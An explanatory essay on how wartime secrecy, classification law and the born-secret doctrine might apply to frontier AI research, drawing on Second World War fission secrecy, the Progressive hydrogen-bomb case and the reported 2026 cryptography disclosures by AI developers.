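# Wartime secrecy and classification applied to AI research

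## What it means to make research secret

Research secrecy means restricting who may learn the methods or results of scientific and technical work. Scientists usually publish their research so that others can check their findings and build on them, but governments have long made exceptions for work related to war, especially on weapons and codes. Artificial intelligence raises new questions about secrecy because a handful of private companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and intelligence agencies now take a close interest in what those models can do.

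In the United States, where the leading AI developers are based, research becomes secret in five main ways. They differ in who decides, what triggers the secrecy and whom it binds.

### Five ways research becomes secret

Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, so that only approved people may see it. Presidents write almost all of the American rules by executive order, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) points out, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

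- The official has written authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include cryptology and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security".
- The official expects disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

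The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

If a university team working on a federal grant finds a result that its members think should be classified, they must protect it and promptly send it to the agency responsible for the subject, which has 30 days to decide. The order would not ordinarily cover a team that reached the same result without government money or a government contract, because the government would neither own nor control the work. Officials also may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, or use classification to hide mistakes or restrain competition.

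Once an official has classified a finding, anyone who summarizes or restates it in a new document must carry the marking over, even if they have no authority to classify information themselves. For 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million of these derivative ones. The figures are rough, and according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the data were so poor that the government has published no such count since.

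Nuclear information falls under a different rule, based on its subject. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page defines the term, following the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Under the doctrine that lawyers call "born secret", such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced or owns it. If a physicist worked out a new bomb design at home from textbooks, the doctrine would make it secret before any official had seen it, and it would stay secret until officials released it.

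The government can issue a secrecy order only after someone applies for a US patent, and each order covers a single invention. If the head of an interested agency concludes that publishing the application or granting the patent would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue the order, as the patent office explained in the Federal Register (2025). The office then withholds the application and the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). The Federation notes that this power extends to private inventions the government neither owns nor controls, so an engineer who designs an antenna with her own savings and files for a patent can receive an order.

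The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* table, built from patent office figures, shows 6,471 invention secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. Officials imposed 356 of them that year, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020. The Army, Navy and Air Force sponsored 293 of the 356. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, an order in force during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

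Export controls limit who may receive research without marking the research itself. If a company in Ohio shows controlled technology to an engineer from abroad, US regulators treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country, even though nothing has crossed a border. *What is a deemed export?*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that the company needs a license first unless the recipient is a US citizen, a permanent resident or a person with protected status. Fundamental research needs no license if its results are "ordinarily published and shared broadly within the scientific community", so a laboratory that stops publishing weakens its claim to this exemption.

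The penalties can be heavy. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to develop plasma technology for drone wings, and in 2005 and 2006 he passed technical data from it to a Chinese citizen. After a trial in September 2008, a federal court sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Prosecutors relied on the Arms Export Control Act, which covers military goods and data, rather than the deemed-export rule. Because the data came from a government contract, the case is weak evidence about research that a company funds itself.

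The government can also keep research secret by agreement, without a marking, an order or a license. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, both developers of frontier models, disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They cited no law requiring any of this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused code-breaking research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, according to unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

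It is hard for outsiders to tell how voluntary such an agreement is. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, which he likened to "a secret regulatory regime". He also found it unclear whether every company had complied with the request to pause. Formal secrecy at least leaves a record. A classified document is marked with the official who classified it, the reason, and a date or event for release, and people with access may challenge its status before an appeals panel. The patent office counts its secrecy orders. An informal understanding may leave no record, and the public learned of this one because the companies and some officials chose to talk.

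### How trade secrecy differs

Companies keep a lot of research secret without government involvement. A trade secret is information that a firm guards because competitors would profit from it, such as the exact data and methods behind a commercial AI model. The law punishes people who steal a trade secret or break a promise to keep it, but it does not stop a rival from independently discovering and publishing the same thing. The firm may publish the secret whenever it likes, or show it to an outside tester under contract.

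In each of the five ways described above, the state has some say over disclosure, so the firm no longer decides alone. This differs least from commercial secrecy when a company withholds research by agreement, because a laboratory that keeps quiet for profit looks the same to outsiders as one that keeps quiet on request. The distinction matters for predictions about war because companies already keep much frontier AI research closed for commercial reasons, and only the further loss would be due to the government.

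### Clearances and compartments

Secrecy also limits what insiders may know. A security clearance is official approval, after a background check, for a person to see classified information. Under the White House order, a person with a clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know before seeing classified information. A need to know exists when someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the particular information to carry out, or help with, a lawful government function. Scientific curiosity and a wish to check someone else's work on one's own initiative do not qualify.

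The need-to-know rule leads to compartmentalization, which means giving each cleared person only the part of the secret that their job requires. In a compartmentalized AI project, one team might prepare the training data, another might design the training method and a third might test the finished model, while only a few managers could see all of the work. A spy in one team would learn little, but a tester who noticed odd behavior might be unable to find out whether something in the data had caused it.

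For the most sensitive work, senior officials can set up a special access program, which has tighter rules than its classification level normally requires. They must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual criteria for access would not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives body that supervises the classification system, ordinarily has access to these programs, but for extraordinarily sensitive ones an agency head may limit that access to the office's director.

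Private employees who do sensitive government work often need clearances too. The Jerusalem Post notes that governments have rarely required clearances for theoretical science. Much AI research is closer to mathematics than to weapons engineering.

### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. For example, a new training method might let a model solve harder problems or do the same work with less computing power. Safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Safety researchers might look for signs that a model is deceiving its users, or build a monitor that catches an AI agent breaking its instructions.

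A single project can advance both safety and capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer, but also more useful to anyone who wants to instruct it, including soldiers. The cryptographic findings of 2026 are another example. Anthropic and OpenAI explained that they test their models' cryptographic abilities for safety, to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time. Yet the tests also found weaknesses that a hostile government would like to have, and officials had obvious reasons to keep the details quiet. When the safety findings and the sensitive details are in the same document, an official could not easily release one without the other.

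Making research secret can limit publication, outside auditing and academic scrutiny. Publication lets anyone repeat or use the methods and results, or find mistakes in them. Outside auditing gives people or organizations not employed by the developer enough access to test its models or check its safety claims. Academic scrutiny lets university researchers, who do not depend on the product's success, choose their own questions and dispute the developer's answers.

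Cryptographers have long argued for this kind of exposure. The two companies repeated the argument in the same statement that announced what they were withholding, writing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". It is less certain that this holds for an AI model's good behavior, because a published weakness may help attackers before anyone can fix it.

### The argument to be tested

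People who worry about a wartime AI program often hold some version of the following argument.

1. War leads governments to put decisive research, meaning research that they think could settle the outcome, behind secrecy.
2. Legal means exist to reach private AI research.
3. Secrecy would cut safety work off from the openness it needs.
4. Capabilities work would continue with smaller losses.

Therefore war would tilt AI development against safety.

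The conclusion is that secrecy would slow safety work more than capabilities work. It could be true even if both slowed, but not if capabilities work slowed as much as safety work. It would also fail if no government could lawfully compel a private laboratory and the laboratories refused to cooperate, although the agreements of 2026 suggest that compulsion may not always be necessary.

Premise 1 is about how governments behave. The Second World War is its historical test, and the conduct of governments and AI companies in 2025 and 2026 bears on whether a new war would make frontier AI research secret in the same way. Premise 2 is a legal claim that depends on how far the born secret doctrine reaches, which existing statutes could bind an AI company that takes no government money, and how the government fared when it tried to restrict cryptography, a branch of mathematics that private researchers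 were free to study.

Premise 3 depends on what safety researchers lose when they cannot publish, and on whether outside auditors can work under classification. Its critics reply that secrecy may protect safety by keeping dangerous methods from thieves and rivals. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China will steal such methods. Premise 4 depends on whether money, computing power and staff with security clearances can make up for the free exchange of ideas, which capabilities researchers would also lose. If they cannot, secrecy might slow capabilities research more than safety research.

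## How the Second World War made science secret

Nuclear fission is the main historical case behind the first premise, that war leads governments to make decisive research secret. German chemists discovered in December 1938 that the uranium nucleus can split, and within weeks physicists in several countries saw that splitting it might release enormous energy. By August 1945, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, almost nobody published on the subject. Physicists, not governments, started the secrecy, and for more than a year the US government left it to them.

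### The physicists' own attempt

In 1933, before anyone had discovered fission, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realized that if a particle striking a nucleus could release two more particles, each of those might strike another nucleus, and the reaction would grow. As the historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea of this chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists correctly thought his mechanism was unworkable, and they considered secrecy alien to science.

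Fission offered a better mechanism for a chain reaction. Early in 1939 Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep the research secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction unlikely. Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was also studying fission, to warn that he might later send a cable asking the team to withhold results. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the team published its finding that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, the particles that could carry a chain reaction.

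Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They were finishing their papers when German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on March 15. Fermi still opposed secrecy, but he agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay printing. Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

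Leading British physicists promised support, and a rival team in Washington agreed to cooperate. Joliot-Curie refused, for several reasons that Weart identified. The French could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They feared that others would publish first and that they would lose funding for nuclear power. They expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. They had also read an American press release that wrongly said the Washington team had already announced their discovery.

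The Columbia group gave up on secrecy and published. On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. A single refusal had ended the pact, because any laboratory that stayed silent while another published would lose the credit without making anyone safer.

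### The graphite measurement

Szilard then tried to hold back individual results. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. A few months later he asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement Fermi had made with a graduate student, Herbert Anderson. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, which is almost pure carbon, could work. Fermi lost his temper at the request, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilard's side and Fermi complied.

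In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German program relied instead on heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, attributes this reliance to Bothe's error and notes that Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted the supply from Norway. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

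*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this story, which, if true, would make the episode a great success for secrecy. Both sides measured how far neutrons traveled through graphite and calculated absorption from that distance and a figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The scattering figure they used was nearly a fifth too low, so both overestimated absorption, which is measured in millibarns and reflects how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron. After correcting the error, Park and colleagues got 7.7 millibarns for Bothe's graphite, 4.1 to 5.5 for the graphites that Fermi's team considered, and about 3.2 for pure carbon.

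Most of the difference came from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly and that manufacturers could not remove by heating. The Americans could make graphite from an exceptionally pure Pennsylvania petroleum coke. The German manufacturer, Siemens, had used American coke too, but its imports stopped in January 1940. Bothe was therefore right that the graphite he could get was impractical, although he wrongly blamed the carbon itself.

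The American figure could still have helped the Germans by showing them that they needed purer graphite rather than a different material, though they would then have had to find the coke to make it. The Germans also failed to use what they knew. Some months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen measured the boron in Siemens graphite, but Bothe apparently never learned of the result directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with this result and a better scattering figure, Bothe could have put carbon's absorption at 5.0 millibarns, almost the same as the 4.9 that the Americans used.

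Withholding the measurement probably denied Germany a useful clue, but there is little reason to think it prevented a German bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports that historians generally accept Mark Walker's explanation that Germany had no equivalent of the American bomb project because officials and scientists did not believe anyone could build the weapon in time to use it in the war.

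### A committee to screen papers

In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper arguing that inside a reactor the common form of uranium, which is hard to split, would turn into a new element that splits easily. That element, later named plutonium, fueled the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. Then, on June 15, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted.

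Physicists as far away as Britain protested when McMillan and Abelson published their work. According to Weart, the two had not connected it with fission. They could not have read Turner's argument in a journal because he had withheld it, and people who do not know a secret cannot easily tell which of their own results would reveal it.

The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who had proposed that the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, should control what American journals published on fission. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the government's official account of the bomb project, describes the arrangement. When editors doubted whether they should publish a paper, they sent it to Breit, directly or through the chairman of the parent committee. Breit mailed copies to his uranium subcommittee,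 collected the members' opinions and told the editor whether to print it.

The committee had no legal power, so it relied on goodwill. Breit let sensitive papers circulate among a limited number of researchers, and he told editors that he expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. Szilard had gone further and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publication, since they had not yet made their names. In an interview with the American Institute of Physics (1975), Breit recalled that the reviewers had no official clearance and that he had trusted them anyway. Prejudice against Szilard kept him out of the group, even though he had started the effort.

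Within a year the scheme had the cooperation of 237 journals in every field related to national defense, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. It is less clear how many papers the reviewers held back. The nearest figure comes from *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published*, a 2024 article in the American Physical Society's magazine *APS News*. In 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review* listed 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that authors had voluntarily withheld during the war. The list leaves out other journals and work that authors never submitted.

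The small number does not reflect how much research was lost from public view. The Smyth Report explains that editors soon had almost nothing to refer to the committee because most physicists had gone into war work. TIME's *Hush Hushed* reported in 1942 that speakers had read only 50 papers at an American Physical Society meeting that usually had 150 or more. Far more research was lost because physicists had stopped writing for the public than because reviewers stopped their papers.

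### Government control

The government took over by funding the work. In June 1940 President Roosevelt placed the existing uranium committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush's committee later became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which he also led. Columbia received the first uranium contract, for $40,000, that November. A year later there were sixteen projects, together worth about $300,000.

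Bush used secrecy to control people as well as documents. In February 1942 the Navy refused a security clearance to Arthur Compton, one of the main scientists working on fission, because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overrode the Navy. He argued in a letter that a scientist who seemed a security risk might be safer inside the project, bound by an oath and under observation, than outside it and free to talk. He added that if the work came close to practical results, the government should take in and control "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject. The historian Alex Wellerstein published the letter in *Documents from Restricted Data*, a companion to his 2021 history of nuclear secrecy.

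The next month Roosevelt approved an Army-led program to build the bomb, the Manhattan Project, and demanded "absolute secrecy". Officials came to interpret this as an order to hide the project's existence. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, insisted on strict compartmentalization, but most of the scientists wanted to exchange ideas freely. In June 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb, wrote a policy intended as a compromise.

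The project's leaders also kept it secret from Congress, which was responsible for checking how the government spent public money. According to Wellerstein, they thought Germany probably could not stop the project even if it found out, but Congress could, by cutting the budget or forcing a public debate. Several members tried to investigate, including Senator Harry Truman. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to oppose the project's funding and publicize the rumors he had heard unless officials told him the secret. Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused, and Engel eventually backed down.

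### The silence gives the secret away

By October 1939 scientists around the world had published almost a hundred articles on fission, so readers could notice when publication stopped. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, was serving as an officer in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's profile of him, he came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb.

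Flerov's letter was only part of what started the Soviet program. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. Published papers had also prompted an earlier warning. In February 1941, Maslov's *Letter to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* cited recent research, most of it published abroad, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Soviet physicists had learned from open publication what might work, and the later halt in publication suggested that someone else had taken the idea seriously.

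Any reader of the American press could have drawn a similar conclusion. A wartime issue of TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, that scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. In early 1945 a group of visiting Indian scientists alarmed project security by asking to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. They insisted that they had worked out for themselves what the Americans were doing. Secrecy protected the details of the bomb better than it hid that the United States was building one.

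### What came back after 1945

Quist's *Security Classification of Information* counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, because it revealed that a uranium bomb worked. The government published the Smyth Report days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth and Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, had drawn up rules for what it could contain. They considered whether a fact would help readers understand the project or help American scientists, and whether competent scientists already knew it or could guess it. They also asked whether it had any real bearing on making bombs, and whether 15 people in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year. The report left out how to construct a bomb.

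The Smyth Report was partly a security measure. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the Department of Energy's technical information office, officials expected that releasing some information would make the remaining secrets easier to keep. In his foreword, Groves told readers not to ask for more information and warned of severe penalties under the Espionage Act for unauthorized disclosure.

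Scientists and contractors pressed for more openness, and in November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a declassification policy. Tolman assembled a committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer. They accepted that if war was likely within five or ten years, close control of much scientific information was probably justified. But they thought such control would weaken the country disastrously, perhaps twenty years later, and that the country's long-term strength depended on "a completely free and open development of science".

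The committee listed eight reasons for releasing information and three for withholding it. The reasons for release included that the information would advance science and technology, and that outsiders already knew it or could easily work it out. The reasons for withholding were harm to military security, to the American position in international negotiations, or to the government's patents. The committee then sorted the project's topics into those to release now, those to possibly release later, and those not to release. It recommended that reviewers see only the part of this list they needed, because the whole list would give an overall picture of the project.

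Declassification was slow because reviewers worked through documents one at a time, and each needed approval from a laboratory director, then an expert reviewer, and finally an Army declassification office. At first the Army would publish only what the guide explicitly cleared, until project scientists objected that reviewers were supposed to use their judgment. Reviewers had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, which many scientists outside the project dismissed as insignificant. The pace improved in 1947, when about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000.

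Physicists who had withheld papers voluntarily could publish them after the war largely on their own decision, while those who had worked for the Manhattan Project needed official permission. In March 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review* sent his list of 18 withheld papers to the president of the American Physical Society, then asked Tolman whether it was proper to publish them. Tolman replied that such an article was "the property of the author" and that neither author nor editor was legally obliged to consult anyone, though it would be prudent to take advice in case something breached the Espionage Act. Many of the papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, appeared in the April issue.

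Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show that the remaining secrets were not worth keeping. In the fall of 1945 they began working out the physics of the bomb from the Smyth Report and their own knowledge (Physics Today, 2012). The published version of their book stopped partway through a chapter, leaving out pages on implosion, the technique of squeezing a bomb's core until it explodes. Those pages became public only decades later, when The Nuclear Secrecy Blog posted the chapter from the files of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947.

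Most fission science returned to the open, but much of the knowledge of how to build weapons stayed secret. Congress made secrecy the default for that knowledge in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which had no end date tied to the war. The Tolman committee had expected controls to loosen as science and world politics changed, but the Act let officials release information only if doing so would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". Quist notes that officials found this hard to conclude about almost any technical fact.

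### Was it the war or the discovery?

American fission research went from voluntary restraint to expert review and then to state ownership, and the timing suggests that the war was the cause. After fighting began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission and anything else remotely military. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, kept publishing almost freely. Physicists in all five countries were working from the same published discoveries, so the discoveries alone cannot explain the difference.

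In the United States too, the expectation of war was enough to bring in secrecy. NIST's *World War II Research*, an official history of the old Bureau of Standards, dates effective control of American journals to the period after Hitler invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940. That June, as France was collapsing, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley agreed to Breit's plan. He told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The United States did not enter the war for another eighteen months. Secrecy also spread well beyond fission. In 1942 the American Chemical Society left reports on explosives, plastics and rubber technology out of one of its meetings.

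The discovery explains why nuclear secrecy was so severe and lasted so long. Szilard had wanted such secrecy years before the war, and Roosevelt demanded absolute secrecy for the bomb, above all other secret projects. The Tolman committee kept some topics secret even after Germany and Japan surrendered.

The case therefore supports the first premise, though the physicists recognized the importance of fission well before the government did. When Szilard raised the need for secrecy with the government's uranium committee in April 1940, the only response came from an admiral who suggested that the scientists might censor themselves. By November 1941, the sixteen uranium projects had received about $300,000, while officials had approved several million dollars for a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Strict state secrecy came only after officials decided that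 a bomb was worth building. That delay could be much shorter with AI, because the NSA is already examining unreleased models.

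## Born secret: classification by subject

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 extended the Manhattan Project's secrecy into peacetime by making nuclear information born secret. A similar law for AI could apply even to a private laboratory that had never taken government money, so the Act is the natural model for anyone who wants Congress to make AI research secret.

### What the Act covers

The 1946 Act set the three subjects of Restricted Data, which are atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material and the use of that material for energy. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry. The new definition covered the design of weapons as well as their manufacture and use, and it replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material". A drawing of a bomb's core, a new way to enrich uranium and a test of reactor fuel would all be Restricted Data unless officials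 had already released the information.

The 1954 Act also made release easier by requiring officials to rule out only "undue risk" to the common defense and security, rather than any harm. Mark and Scher (2025), who favor legal limits on dangerous AI research, say in *Governing AI R&D* that the change showed born secrets need not stay secret forever. Under the current rules, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the Department of Energy and the Defense Department must agree before releasing data mainly about the military use of atomic weapons, and the President settles any dispute. The two departments may also move such data out of the born-secret category and protect it as ordinary defense information. They can later move it back if it concerns weapon design.

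The law requires officials to review the whole category continuously. But the Department of Energy did not carry out its first fundamental review of nuclear classification until 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Look Back at Secrecy Reform*.

Thinking of a bomb design is not a crime under the Act, but communicating it may be. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, quoted the penalties then in force. A person who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intended that result. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone about to break the law.

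Under ordinary classification, information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson call such information "born in the open". They contrast it with the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976. The government classified his work even though he had used only public information.

The government rarely prosecutes people over Restricted Data. Mark and Scher explain that a trial may force prosecutors to reveal the information they want to protect, so agencies often discipline employees quietly instead. Prosecutors have also preferred other laws. In 2008 they accused Ben-Ami Kadish of passing about 150 documents, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, to an Israeli agent, and charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act.

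### The hydrogen bomb article

Only one court has squarely tested the born secret doctrine against the First Amendment. The case began with Howard Morland, a freelance writer who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. He hoped that explaining how a hydrogen bomb worked would make the weapon seem real to the public. He and his editors also wanted to challenge the Act in court.

Morland (2005) later described his sources. In January 1978 he asked a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and a student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government made bomb parts, offered a partial answer. Morland then studied drawings in two encyclopedias and interviewed five prominent experts, each of whom either didn't know the secret or didn't want to help. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, gave him $500 for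 travel, and he took unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components. In November 1978 a Manhattan Project veteran made a remark about one of the encyclopedia drawings, and Morland realized how to combine the two drawings.

On February 27, 1979, the Department of Energy received a copy of the article from the magazine, which asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused. The government sued on March 8, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

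The government was asking for a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court recognized a narrow wartime exception, under which the government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, and lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

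On March 26 Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed passages, and he gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He had found concepts in the article that were vital to the bomb and absent from the public sources he had seen. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, writing, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would not work. He recalled that in the late 1930s, French physicists had overlooked a simple point about chain reactions and nobody had noticed for about a year.

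Warren's main argument was that a later court could repair the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article, but nobody could repair the harm if wrongly allowing it helped "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He also thought the Pentagon Papers case was different because those papers were historical, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no law as specific as the Atomic Energy Act applied to them. *The Progressive* argued that a prior restraint was especially hard to justify in peacetime. Warren answered that a nuclear war could begin without warning, and he applied the Supreme Court's wartime exception anyway.

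Warren's findings do not fit Stewart's test well. He found that the article "could" help a country build a hydrogen bomb faster, and concluded that the damage would be direct and immediate. A country with the article would still have needed scientists, factories and time. In effect, Warren accepted a lower probability of harm because the possible harm was so great.

Goodale, an executive of the company that owned *The New York Times*, had attacked the government's case three days before the ruling. The Act punishes people who "communicate" Restricted Data, and in the Pentagon Papers case the trial judge had held that the same word in the Espionage Act did not cover publication. Warren ruled that publishing in a magazine did count. Goodale's other objection is harder to answer. The government argued that Morland had created a secret by combining public facts, but every invention combines known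 facts, so by that reasoning the government could claim any invention in the field. Goodale nevertheless thought the magazine might be wise to stop fighting the case, because its facts were unsympathetic and a loss could establish the born secret doctrine in law.

Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, but the debate before the United States built the hydrogen bomb suggests otherwise. According to Wellerstein, scientists could publicly make moral and political arguments against the bomb, but not technical objections that might expose weaknesses. One such objection was that American cities, many of them clustered on the coasts, were more vulnerable to hydrogen bombs than Soviet cities were.

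The injunction held for about six months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report on hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. In August Chuck Hansen circulated a letter with his own guesses at the secret, and a newspaper published it. The government then asked the courts to declare the case moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, is a one-word dismissal dated October 1.

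*The Progressive* printed the article unaltered in its November issue. A month later Morland published a page of corrections, because he had learned from the court papers that several ideas the government had tried to suppress were wrong. In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine complained that courts would not review the Act until another publisher lost its rights for long enough to bring a case. No higher court has ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional, and Warren's opinion does not bind other judges. The government can still use the Act against a publisher, but it might lose.

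### Companies that met the doctrine

The doctrine has also affected businesses. In the late 1960s Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, became interested in using lasers to fuse hydrogen for energy. According to Scienceline, the Atomic Energy Commission was not interested in his ideas, so he turned to the Defense Department and then to Keeve Siegel, a professor turned entrepreneur whose company, KMS Industries, backed him.

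The work came close to weapons science because a hydrogen bomb also compresses and heats its fuel. A classification bulletin from the AEC (1969) made work on compressing a plasma (a hot, electrically charged gas) by external inertial pressure secret, but not work on heating a uniform, isolated mass with a focused energy source or on compressing plasma purely with electromagnetic fields. Two researchers could therefore use similar lasers and have only one's work classified, because of how they compressed the fuel.

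In an interview with the American Institute of Physics, Brueckner recalled going to the Commission's headquarters to tell its director of classification about the work. KMS Industries and its subsidiary KMS Fusion tried to get patents. Although they were spending their own money on their own idea, they needed the Commission's approval to continue, which they obtained.

KMS also weakened the secrecy around the field. According to Inverse, Brueckner's patent filings led the government in the 1970s to declassify early laser fusion work by one of its scientists. Other laser fusion work stayed secret much longer. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that the Department of Energy did not decide to release significant portions of the program until December 1993, about 24 years after Brueckner's visit.

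In 2001 the department applied the doctrine to another private technology, the SILEX process, which Silex Systems of Australia developed to enrich uranium with lasers. Enriched uranium is special nuclear material, so the department classified some of the privately generated information about the process as Restricted Data. The SILEX and KMS cases show that the doctrine can bind a company without shutting it down. Neither case tested whether the doctrine would survive a challenge from a company that refused to cooperate.

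### When a chatbot designs a weapon

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI output. If a chatbot gave a user working instructions for a nuclear bomb, Zhang and Henderson think its developer could well be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had assembled the instructions from public sources, as Morland did. Incorrect instructions might also count, since the definition covers "all data" on weapon design and the government tried to suppress Morland's errors along with his correct conclusions.

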